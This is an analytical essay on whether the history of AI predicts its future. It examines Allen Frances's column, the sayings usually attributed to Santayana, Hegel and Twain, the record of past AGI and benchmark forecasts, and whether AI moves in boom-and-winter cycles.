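# Is the History of AI a Reliable Guide to Its Future?

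## Three sayings about learning from history, and what they claim about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, playing chess or diagnosing disease. Since the 1950s, researchers and commentators have tried to forecast when the field will reach human-level AI and what will follow. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Nearly every forecast relies on the past in some way. Some people point to earlier predictions that failed, while others extend a trend line, count similar cases or compare AI with electricity. Even the few who argue that AI breaks with all precedent need a view of what the precedents were.

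The American psychiatrist Allen Frances is chair emeritus of psychiatry at Duke University and chaired the task force for DSM-IV, the fourth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. In September 2025 he introduced a weekly series on chatbots in *Stay Updated on AI Chatbots With a New Series From Allen Frances* (2025). *Does The 400 Year History Of AI Predict Its Future?* (2025), which he published in Psychiatric Times the same month, begins with three sayings. He credits the philosopher George Santayana with the saying that those who do not learn from history are doomed to repeat it, the philosopher Georg Hegel with the saying that the only thing we learn from history is that we learn nothing from it, and the novelist Mark Twain with the saying that history doesn't repeat itself, but it does rhyme. The wording is Frances's, and he thinks all three men were right. He then asks how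 far the history of AI helps in predicting its future, and answers, "Sadly, not very."

Frances argues that AI's power and reach have grown more in the past four years than in the previous 400, and that AI has begun to behave in ways its programmers did not intend. This may be a tipping point, after which change becomes much faster or hard to reverse. If so, he argues, the human past is an "untrustworthy prologue" to what comes next.

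Most of the essay is a chronology of 29 dated entries. It runs from René Descartes's mechanical toys in 1632, through Gottfried Leibniz's calculator, Ada Lovelace's program, the vacuum tube and the transistor, to a chatbot's success in 2025 at the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Ten of the entries date from 2015 or later. This may reflect real acceleration, but chroniclers remember recent events best, and most lists of this kind have more entries towards the end. The omissions matter more. Frances leaves out the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s and the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed after high expectations, so readers can't tell from the list how often excitement about AI turned out to be mistaken.

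The field is much younger than 400 years. The Telegraph India's *The bot whisperer* dates its name to 1956, when scientists met at Dartmouth College. Early researchers wrote symbolic programs, which applied hand-written rules to words, logical statements or positions in a game. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, the first chatbot, followed in 1966. Expert systems encoded a specialist's knowledge as a large set of such rules. Stanford's MYCIN, from the early 1970s, used symptoms and laboratory findings to help doctors choose antibiotics for severe infections. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the 2010s deep learning displaced hand-written rules in much of the field. Engineers build a network of many layers of simple artificial neurons, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network's outputs are correct on a large number of examples. Large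 language models are networks of this kind that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and ChatGPT made them familiar to the public in November 2022 (Frances puts its release in 2023). Developers have since built agents, in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to work through tasks with many steps.

After setting history aside, Frances uses it to make forecasts. He describes optimists who expect abundance, sceptics who see a glorified sentence-completion machine, and "apocalyptics", himself included, who fear that AI will wipe humanity out. He writes that most species that become much smarter than others tend to eliminate or subjugate them. He sees no limit to corporate greed or government irresponsibility, and his evidence is how companies and governments have behaved so far. He also appeals to the recent past when he argues that the sceptics underestimate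 the giant steps AI has taken in a short time.

He does the same in other columns. That October, in Psychiatric Times (2025), he credited Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with predicting that scientists would lose control of their creations. In January 2026, in Psychiatric Times' *Reactions to the Brave New World of Chatbots* (2026), he drew a trend from the whole of human history, writing that technological revolutions are speeding up exponentially: toolmaking took at least 300,000 years, agriculture 11,000, and industry 200.

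If the tipping point has made the past untrustworthy, we should also discard these grounds for pessimism. Frances avoids the contradiction if he means that human conduct might stay predictable while the technology does not, since the people who build, sell and regulate the new machines are not themselves new. But then history would be a fair guide to half of the problem, which is much more than "not very" helpful. This reading also doesn't justify the comparison with cleverer species. It assumes that an AI system would treat its inferiors as an evolved animal does, but Frances himself calls AI an "alien" form of intelligence.

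A system can also be past its tipping point and still be predictable. Once someone pushes a boulder off a ledge, for example, everyone knows which way it will go.

### What the three authors wrote

In *The Life of Reason*, Santayana wrote, "Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Santayana* places the line on page 284 of the 1905 volume *Reason in Common Sense* and lists it among his least accurately quoted. In the surrounding passage, Santayana argues that progress depends on "retentiveness", or keeping what one has learned. He describes a young mind as too easily distracted to keep anything, and a mature mind as able to take in events and add new habits to old instincts. An old mind no longer takes anything in and repeats itself mechanically. People therefore repeat the past through rigidity as well as forgetting,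 and he warns that "in a moving world readaptation is the price of longevity."

Santayana's sentence is about people who forget the past, and it does not imply that people who remember it can predict the future. A doctor who knows the record of every past epidemic will avoid the old mistakes but may still be surprised by a new virus. Frances goes further than Santayana in saying that the past holds the best lessons for planning the future. Santayana also sets a limit that is relevant to tipping points. He writes that when change is absolute, nothing remains that could improve, and there is no common standard for comparing before and after. His example is Latin, which he says died rather than progressed when it turned into Italian.

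Hegel's saying comes from his lectures on world history. Eduard Gans edited them from Hegel's own notes and those of his students, and published them as *The Philosophy of History* in 1837, six years after Hegel's death. The introduction discusses what Hegel calls pragmatical history, the kind written to instruct rulers. Hegel says experience teaches that peoples and governments have never learned anything from history or acted on principles drawn from it. His reason is that each period has circumstances so peculiar to it that people must act on considerations belonging to that period alone, and "amid the pressure of great events, a general principle gives no help." The French revolutionaries repeatedly appealed to Greek and Roman examples, and Hegel thought nothing could be shallower, because the ancient nations had so little in common with modern ones.

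Frances instead explains the saying by claiming that the lessons of history are often obscure, and that people are usually too arrogant or ignorant to heed even the clear ones. If arrogance and ignorance are the problem, more study of AI's past is worth the effort, because humbler and better-read forecasters should do better. But if Hegel is right about particular circumstances, more study will not help, because past episodes hold no transferable lessons.

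Hegel still believed that reason governs the world and that its history is a rational process. In his *Philosophy of History*, he contrasts nature, which repeats the same cycle, with Spirit (roughly, human mind and culture as they develop over time), where alone anything new arises. So he thought history had a direction but no repeatable lessons. Someone could similarly expect machines to keep getting more capable and still deny that we can learn anything useful about today's agents from the chess programs of 1997.

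The line about rhyme has no known source in Twain, who died in 1910. *Quote Origin*, from the quotation-tracing website Quote Investigator, dates the first attributions to him to 1970. That January the *New York Times* printed a reader's query about where Twain had said it. The same year the Canadian writer John Robert Colombo credited the line to Twain in a poem made of quotations. When asked about it in 2011, Colombo said he thought he had seen the saying in print in the 1960s but had never seen a precise source. The earliest close match is from 1965, in an essay by the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik on the compulsion to repeat in Jewish history. O'Toole (2022), in *Update about the saying*, reported that the historian Yoni Appelbaum had told him of it. Reik wrote that the course of events is "essentially the same, with small variations", and that history perhaps does not repeat itself but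 "merely rhymes". Reik stresses the sameness, whereas Frances uses the line to say that nothing is ever precisely predictable, although a few familiar themes return.

Twain did write about repetition. *The Gilded Age*, his novel with Charles Dudley Warner, says that history never repeats itself, but that the present often seems to be built from broken fragments of old legends, as in a kaleidoscope. Popik's *History doesn't repeat itself, but it does rhyme* reproduces another, gloomier remark, that it is pointless to try to keep history from repeating itself because man's character will always get in the way. This remark is close to Frances's own case for pessimism, and closer than the line he quotes.

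Twain once came across a version of his story "The Celebrated Jumping Frog of Calaveras County" set in classical Greece and took it to be two or three thousand years old. He was delighted because it seemed to confirm a favourite theory of his, that no occurrence is unique. He then learned that a professor in England had made the Greek version from Twain's own text, so the resemblance was no evidence for the theory.

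### The sayings as claims that evidence could count against

Frances says all three sayings are right, and as proverbs they can be. But once each is restated as a claim that could turn out false, some may be true and others false.

Santayana's saying, as people now use it, amounts to the claim that patterns from earlier cases will hold in the next one. If so, forecasts that extend those patterns should be close to what happens, and closer than guesses made without knowing the record. The comparison with such guesses is necessary because a forecast can be right by luck or because the question was easy.

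Hegel's reason becomes the claim that circumstances differ too much for regularities to carry over. In that case forecasters who study earlier cases should do no better than those who ignore them, and a long run of successes by the students of history would count against him. (He was writing about the conduct of rulers, so this stretches his remark to cover something he did not discuss.)

The saying that history rhymes becomes the claim that some patterns recur while the details do not. It is the most plausible of the three and the hardest to test, since after the event anyone can find a resemblance and dismiss the rest as detail. Frances's own chronology includes an example. Weizenbaum built ELIZA, was alarmed by how readily people warmed to it, and spent the rest of his life warning about AI. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could warn the public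 about the dangers of the technology he had helped to create. The two stories have only an alarmed inventor in common, and that resemblance does not show whether either man's alarm was justified. To make the claim testable, a forecaster has to name beforehand which features should recur and which can vary.

Each claim may also be true of a different subject. For example, the density of transistors on a chip might follow a regular curve for decades, while governments' responses to AI follow no regular pattern.

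### Terms, and three separate questions

A historical analogy is an inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some ways, it will resemble it in others. HistoryExtra's *Does history really repeat itself?* (2026) gives a British example. When protests broke out in 1990 against Margaret Thatcher's Community Charge, known as the poll tax, many commentators treated them as a repeat of the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. Both events involved a poll tax and violence in London. The comparison implied that the English, and later the British, would never accept an unfair tax, but two similarities between events six centuries apart are weak evidence for that.

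Forecasters can depend less on any single case by counting many. They choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to be compared with it, and work out the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 3 of 20 comparable projects met their deadline, the base rate is 15%. Frances's remark about what most cleverer species do has the form of a base rate, but he gives no count, and the rate would depend on the reference class. Including crows and dolphins would give a different rate from counting only humans.

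Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Frances mentions the best-known case in computing, Gordon Moore's prediction that chip density would double every two years. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years, provided *d* stays the same. A two-year doubling time therefore gives growth of 2^10, or roughly a thousandfold, in twenty years.

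A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. By the same arithmetic, an advance that multiplies the quantity by *k* is worth *d* × log₂(*k*) years. With a two-year doubling time, a machine 32 times better than its predecessor is worth ten years of progress. Frances's comparison of the past four years with the previous 400 resembles such a measurement, but nobody can check it because "power and reach" has no unit.

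People who argue about the future of AI often treat when advanced AI will arrive, how abruptly it will arrive, and what effects it will have as one question. According to Frances, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029 and that a "Singularity" would follow by 2045, after which humans could no longer understand or control computers. Kurzweil could be right about the dates but wrong about the loss of control. An optimist and someone who expects catastrophe may agree about the date and the speed and disagree only about the effects. Frances's tipping point is mainly a claim about abruptness, yet he concludes from it that the effects are impossible to predict, even though he goes on to predict them himself.

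Different evidence from the past bears on each question. Old forecasts that named a year are evidence about timing, and they are the easiest forecasts to check because many of those years have passed. Long series of measurements show how often progress has come in jumps. The histories of earlier technologies are the usual evidence about effects. A forecaster who was thirty years too early about the date may still be right about what happens to jobs or political power.

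## How past forecasts of AI turned out

Several founders of AI expected human-level AI within a generation, and they were wrong. But some of their colleagues disagreed at the time, and for two decades afterwards hardly anyone published a date. This record only partly supports the claim that experts have always said human-level AI is twenty years away, which people who doubt it is near often use to argue that we should discount what experts say now. Past errors are also a weaker reason to discount current forecasts than they seem, because of how forecasts of human-level AI are scored.

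### What the founders predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of the best-known predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker investigating risks from advanced AI. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no year for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and write music that critics would value. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had forecast.

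In an often-quoted line from 1960, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines could do all of it, so the passage qualifies Simon's economic forecast more than his technological one.

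The mathematician I. J. Good comes closest to the caricature. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 13 to 30 years), provided it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978, then 16 years away. By 1970 he had moved to about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years, for an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He expected such a machine to design better ones and so begin an intelligence explosion of rapid, self-reinforcing progress.

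Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961, aged 33, he said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime" (he died in 2016). In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm."

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described things he never saw and that many of his quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name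 wrong, calling him "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981, so his real expectations in 1970 remain uncertain.

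Other scientists were sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested on a 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. On the same panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs answered Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually be able to read by saying, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that an analyst who had spent more than forty hours on the question in the 1960s would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that hindsight makes this hard to know.

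In the earliest survey of experts, published in 1973, the computer scientist Donald Michie reported when 67 British and American researchers in or near AI expected computers to show adult human intelligence. 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The most common answer was right, since no such machine appeared in the next fifty years. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005.

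By the mid-1970s most researchers had grown wary of optimistic dates for human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems.

### The cluster at twenty years

Much of the statistical support for the saying comes from one database. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

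Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave with 50% probability, or the median expert's year for a panel. For a phrase like "within thirty years", he judged the year from the surrounding text. This makes the forecasts comparable but discards their uncertainty, so a forecast of 1994 give or take ten years looks the same as a confident forecast of 1994.

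Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Individual predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

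Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that experts did no better than non-experts. This was too strong even on their own figures, because similar dates do not imply equal accuracy, and most of the dates had not yet come. The conclusion also rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and the entry "expert authority" appeared in it 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala suggested that these entries had been mistaken for a count of experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was an error.

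As a result, an AI researcher who offered a model or an argument counted as a non-expert, and an outsider who relied on experts counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others were in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into four groups and counted again:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
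|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The forecasts still cluster and still disagree widely, but the claim that expertise makes no difference does not hold up. The data are sparse, but people who worked on AGI gave dates in this window twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Only about a third of all the forecasts fall in the window, so the saying doesn't describe most of them.

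The sample is also lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. A search of the machine-learning community might have found a different pattern.

### Why every expired forecast is a failure

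Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These clustered at the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred from this that recent forecasters were probably repeating old errors. But until human-level AI arrives, every forecast of it that has expired was too early, and no forecast can be shown to have been too late.

We can't tell whether forecasters are good or hopeless by counting how many of their forecasts have failed so far. Suppose sixty forecasters each name a different year from 2001 to 2060 for the arrival of human-level AI, and it arrives in 2035. Their median forecast is about five years too early, which would be a very good result. But by the end of 2025, 25 of the forecasts would already have failed, all of them too early. The same 25 would have failed by then if human-level AI were never going to arrive.

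The failed forecasts are not independent. Good's predicted date of 1978 and Minsky's "within a generation" both failed because nobody had built the kind of machine they predicted by then, so fifteen failed forecasts are closer to one observation than to fifteen. That observation counts against anyone who was confident of an early date, but much less against someone who gave an early date a one-in-ten chance.

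The 15 failures also could not include long forecasts whose dates had not passed by 2012. For example, a researcher who said in 1965 that human-level AI was sixty years away could not yet have been wrong. Some of the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala saw comes from this cut-off.

In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their textbook and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) credits them with correctly predicting that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. At the start of that year, every expired forecast of a computer chess champion had failed, including Simon's, so a sceptic could have discounted theirs too. The paper suggests that most other forecasts of AI did worse because their targets were less specific. Human-level AI has no accepted rating scale like the one used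 in chess.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Shorter-term, more precise forecasts avoid much of the selection problem, because they can turn out too high or too low within a year or two. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems. One was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024), the forecast for 2022 was 12% and the result was 50%.

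Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, called progress on the MATH dataset much faster than the forecasters had predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he added that the results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions and that he had underestimated progress himself. The forecasters had expected a score of 52% for 2025, which he found wild at the time. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score before the start of 2025. It turned out to be 94.8%, so systems had passed 52% before that year began.

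In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its questions covered three AI benchmarks, including MATH, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the progress that occurred on these four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general pessimism about technology does not explain their errors on AI.

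The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The forecasts were clearly too low, but the test was small. A reader commented under the post that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. If so, each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the experts expected the best system to solve about two in 2026.

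In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any system would reach by the end of the year. An 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes 80% of the time. The record was an hour and a half when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before the survey closed, METR, which measures time horizons, published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts were not yet wrong, but because the record can only go up, they would be too low if it rose by more than about twenty minutes in the remaining seven months.

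*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its writer's own predictions from mid-January. By early March, her prediction for the 50% time horizon already looked too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. At one point she thought this had been disproved, but she found the case more ambiguous when she looked closer.

Experts have also moved their long-range forecasts to earlier dates. Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, survey AI researchers about when machines will outperform people at every task. The median answer moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked. The median for the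 full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

Nobody can check these dates yet, and a revision does not prove that the old answer was wrong or that the new one is right. The 2023 respondents may have overreacted to ChatGPT. Respondents also predicted that full automation would come 69 years after machines could beat people at everything. Slow adoption could explain some of that gap, but its size suggests that many of them had not considered the two answers together. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question alone can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year revision.

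### Recent forecasts that were too fast

Some people have kept predicting too much progress. Armstrong and Sotala mention a 2011 forecast that AIs would be replacing scientists and other "thinking professions" within a decade. This had not happened by 2021.

A better test comes from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast what AI would achieve in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so these were people one might expect to overshoot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

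| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
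| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and close or too low for the other five questions. Some respondents had expected the public to become alarmed about job losses and safety, but most people had other concerns.

The SWE-bench miss may be weak evidence of the forecasters' skill, because faulty tests may have made the 88% they expected very hard to reach. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, and put the error rate at 5 to 10%. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500.

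AI Digest gave respondents a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

The best-known fast forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and their capabilities then surge. Its decisive year, 2027, has not begun. The scenario is also faster than the central estimate of Eli Lifland, one of its authors. He has put his median for AGI at around 2031, so progress could be slower than in the scenario without proving him wrong. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its authors' timelines had become slightly shorter.

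### Wider uncertainty, or a correction in one direction?

Armstrong and Sotala recommended dramatically increasing uncertainty about any date for human-level AI, whereas people who cite the founders' mistakes usually argue for a later date. Part of their case does not depend on the faulty comparison. Research on expertise shows that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Neither condition holds for predicting when the first human-level AI will arrive.

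The founders' errors should make a forecaster less certain, and so lead her to take both early and very late dates more seriously. Suppose her median is 2045 and she thinks there is an even chance that the date falls between 2040 and 2050. If she widens that range to 2032–2065, with equal chances of an earlier or later date, she now gives a 25% probability to arrival before 2032. She may previously have given it almost none.

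The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already gives a range about this wide. In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

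Adjusting forecasts in one direction is justified only if forecasts of the same kind have repeatedly missed in the same way and the cause persists. Typical experts and superforecasters have some reason to raise their forecasts of benchmark scores a year or two ahead. The case for doing so is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because many of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. But AI Digest's respondents already expected faster progress and needed little adjustment on most benchmarks, and raising all their forecasts would have made the one for SWE-bench less accurate.

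The record does not justify a comparable shift in the expected date of human-level AI in either direction. The founders underestimated how hard the problem was with the methods of their time, but the selection problem hides any forecasts that will turn out to be too late. Whether the benchmark surprises should move the date earlier depends on how far higher scores indicate progress towards AGI. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, whom Epoch AI contrasts with him and who expects AGI to take several decades. Unexpectedly high scores give Lifland good reason to move his date earlier, but give Erdil much less.

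Short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and views on risks by 2100. Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

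## Whether AI moves in cycles of boom and winter

Even without relying on dated forecasts, a person can argue that enthusiasm for AI is about to collapse because it has collapsed before. Garvy (2018) writes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that AI's booms "have always been followed by busts." Garvy divides AI's history into periods as the Japanese AI community does, where the developer Yutaka Matsuo called the 2010s boom the third.

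A forecast based on this pattern requires an explanation of what causes it. The usual explanation is that researchers promise more than their methods can deliver, and the promises attract money. When results fall short, funders withdraw. A smaller group carries on with little attention until somebody finds a better method, which brings new promises and money. On this theory, the present boom will end when its funders lose patience, and any date for human-level AI that assumes steady investment is too early.

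The doubtful part of the boom-and-winter account is the claim that disappointment leads funders to withdraw. Research often disappoints people, and most fields keep their funding. The account therefore needs evidence that funders cut support for AI because results fell short, and that this happened more than once.

### Two early disappointments

Histories of AI's booms and winters usually begin with machine translation. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had paid for translation projects for about a decade. John Pierce, the sceptic from the 1961 panel, chaired it.

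ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine without a human editor, and that nobody would soon. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In a test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. The committee also printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The 1954 sentences were easier to read because the demonstrators had used simple or specially selected text.

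The government had little need for machine translation anyway. The US Employment Service had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee still thought the science was worth funding, and Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that the report nevertheless ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. Some projects may have closed before the report. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* within about a year of it, found projects at only a few American institutions.

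Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. After two months of reading and correspondence, he wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that most researchers in and around the field admitted they were disappointed. He found some respectable work on automating particular tasks and on modelling the nervous system. He was much less impressed by the robot-building that was supposed to connect the two, so he doubted that AI was a single field.

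He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. A program with ten options at every step must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. Looking twelve steps ahead takes a hundred times as many, so a computer a hundred times faster could look only two steps further in the same time.

Lighthill also suggested judging new forecasts by how earlier ones had turned out. Scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might have human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000, and he was right to doubt those dates. But he wrote that recognising handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach". *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that by 1996 commercial machines were reading cheques with a Bell Labs neural network that recognised handwritten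 digits.

### Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s

According to an overview published with an online copy of the Lighthill report, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. People usually extend this account to the whole field and call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects that broader account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, one of his columns for Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

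Haigh looked for signs that the AI community had shrunk and found that it had grown. The ACM's special interest group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was becoming a larger part of computing, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to the group. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, which is usually described as a golden age for AI.

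Haigh doubts that disappointment was the main cause where funding did disappear. He writes that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, although the overview of the report says the Council wanted an unbiased view. In the United States, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose because members were worried about the military's power over universities, not about whether AI worked.

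Haigh counted people, and a society can gain members while the best-funded laboratories lose grants. He accepts that those laboratories may have suffered, and he presents his figures as a first step. The count of phrases in books also includes books that attacked AI. But an AI winter is supposed to be a fall in interest as well as funding, and interest was growing faster than ever. The remaining evidence for a winter is a collapse of funding in Britain and a harder time for a few famous American laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the memoirs.

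### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

Haigh agrees with the usual story about the late 1980s. His *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how people built expert systems. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, turned their knowledge into rules, ran the rules on test cases and went back to the experts when the program made mistakes. The showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders into manufacturing specifications at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

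Start-ups multiplied, and governments joined in. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind much of the work, campaigned to present a Japanese computing project, the Fifth Generation, as an economic threat to the United States. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military uses of AI, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

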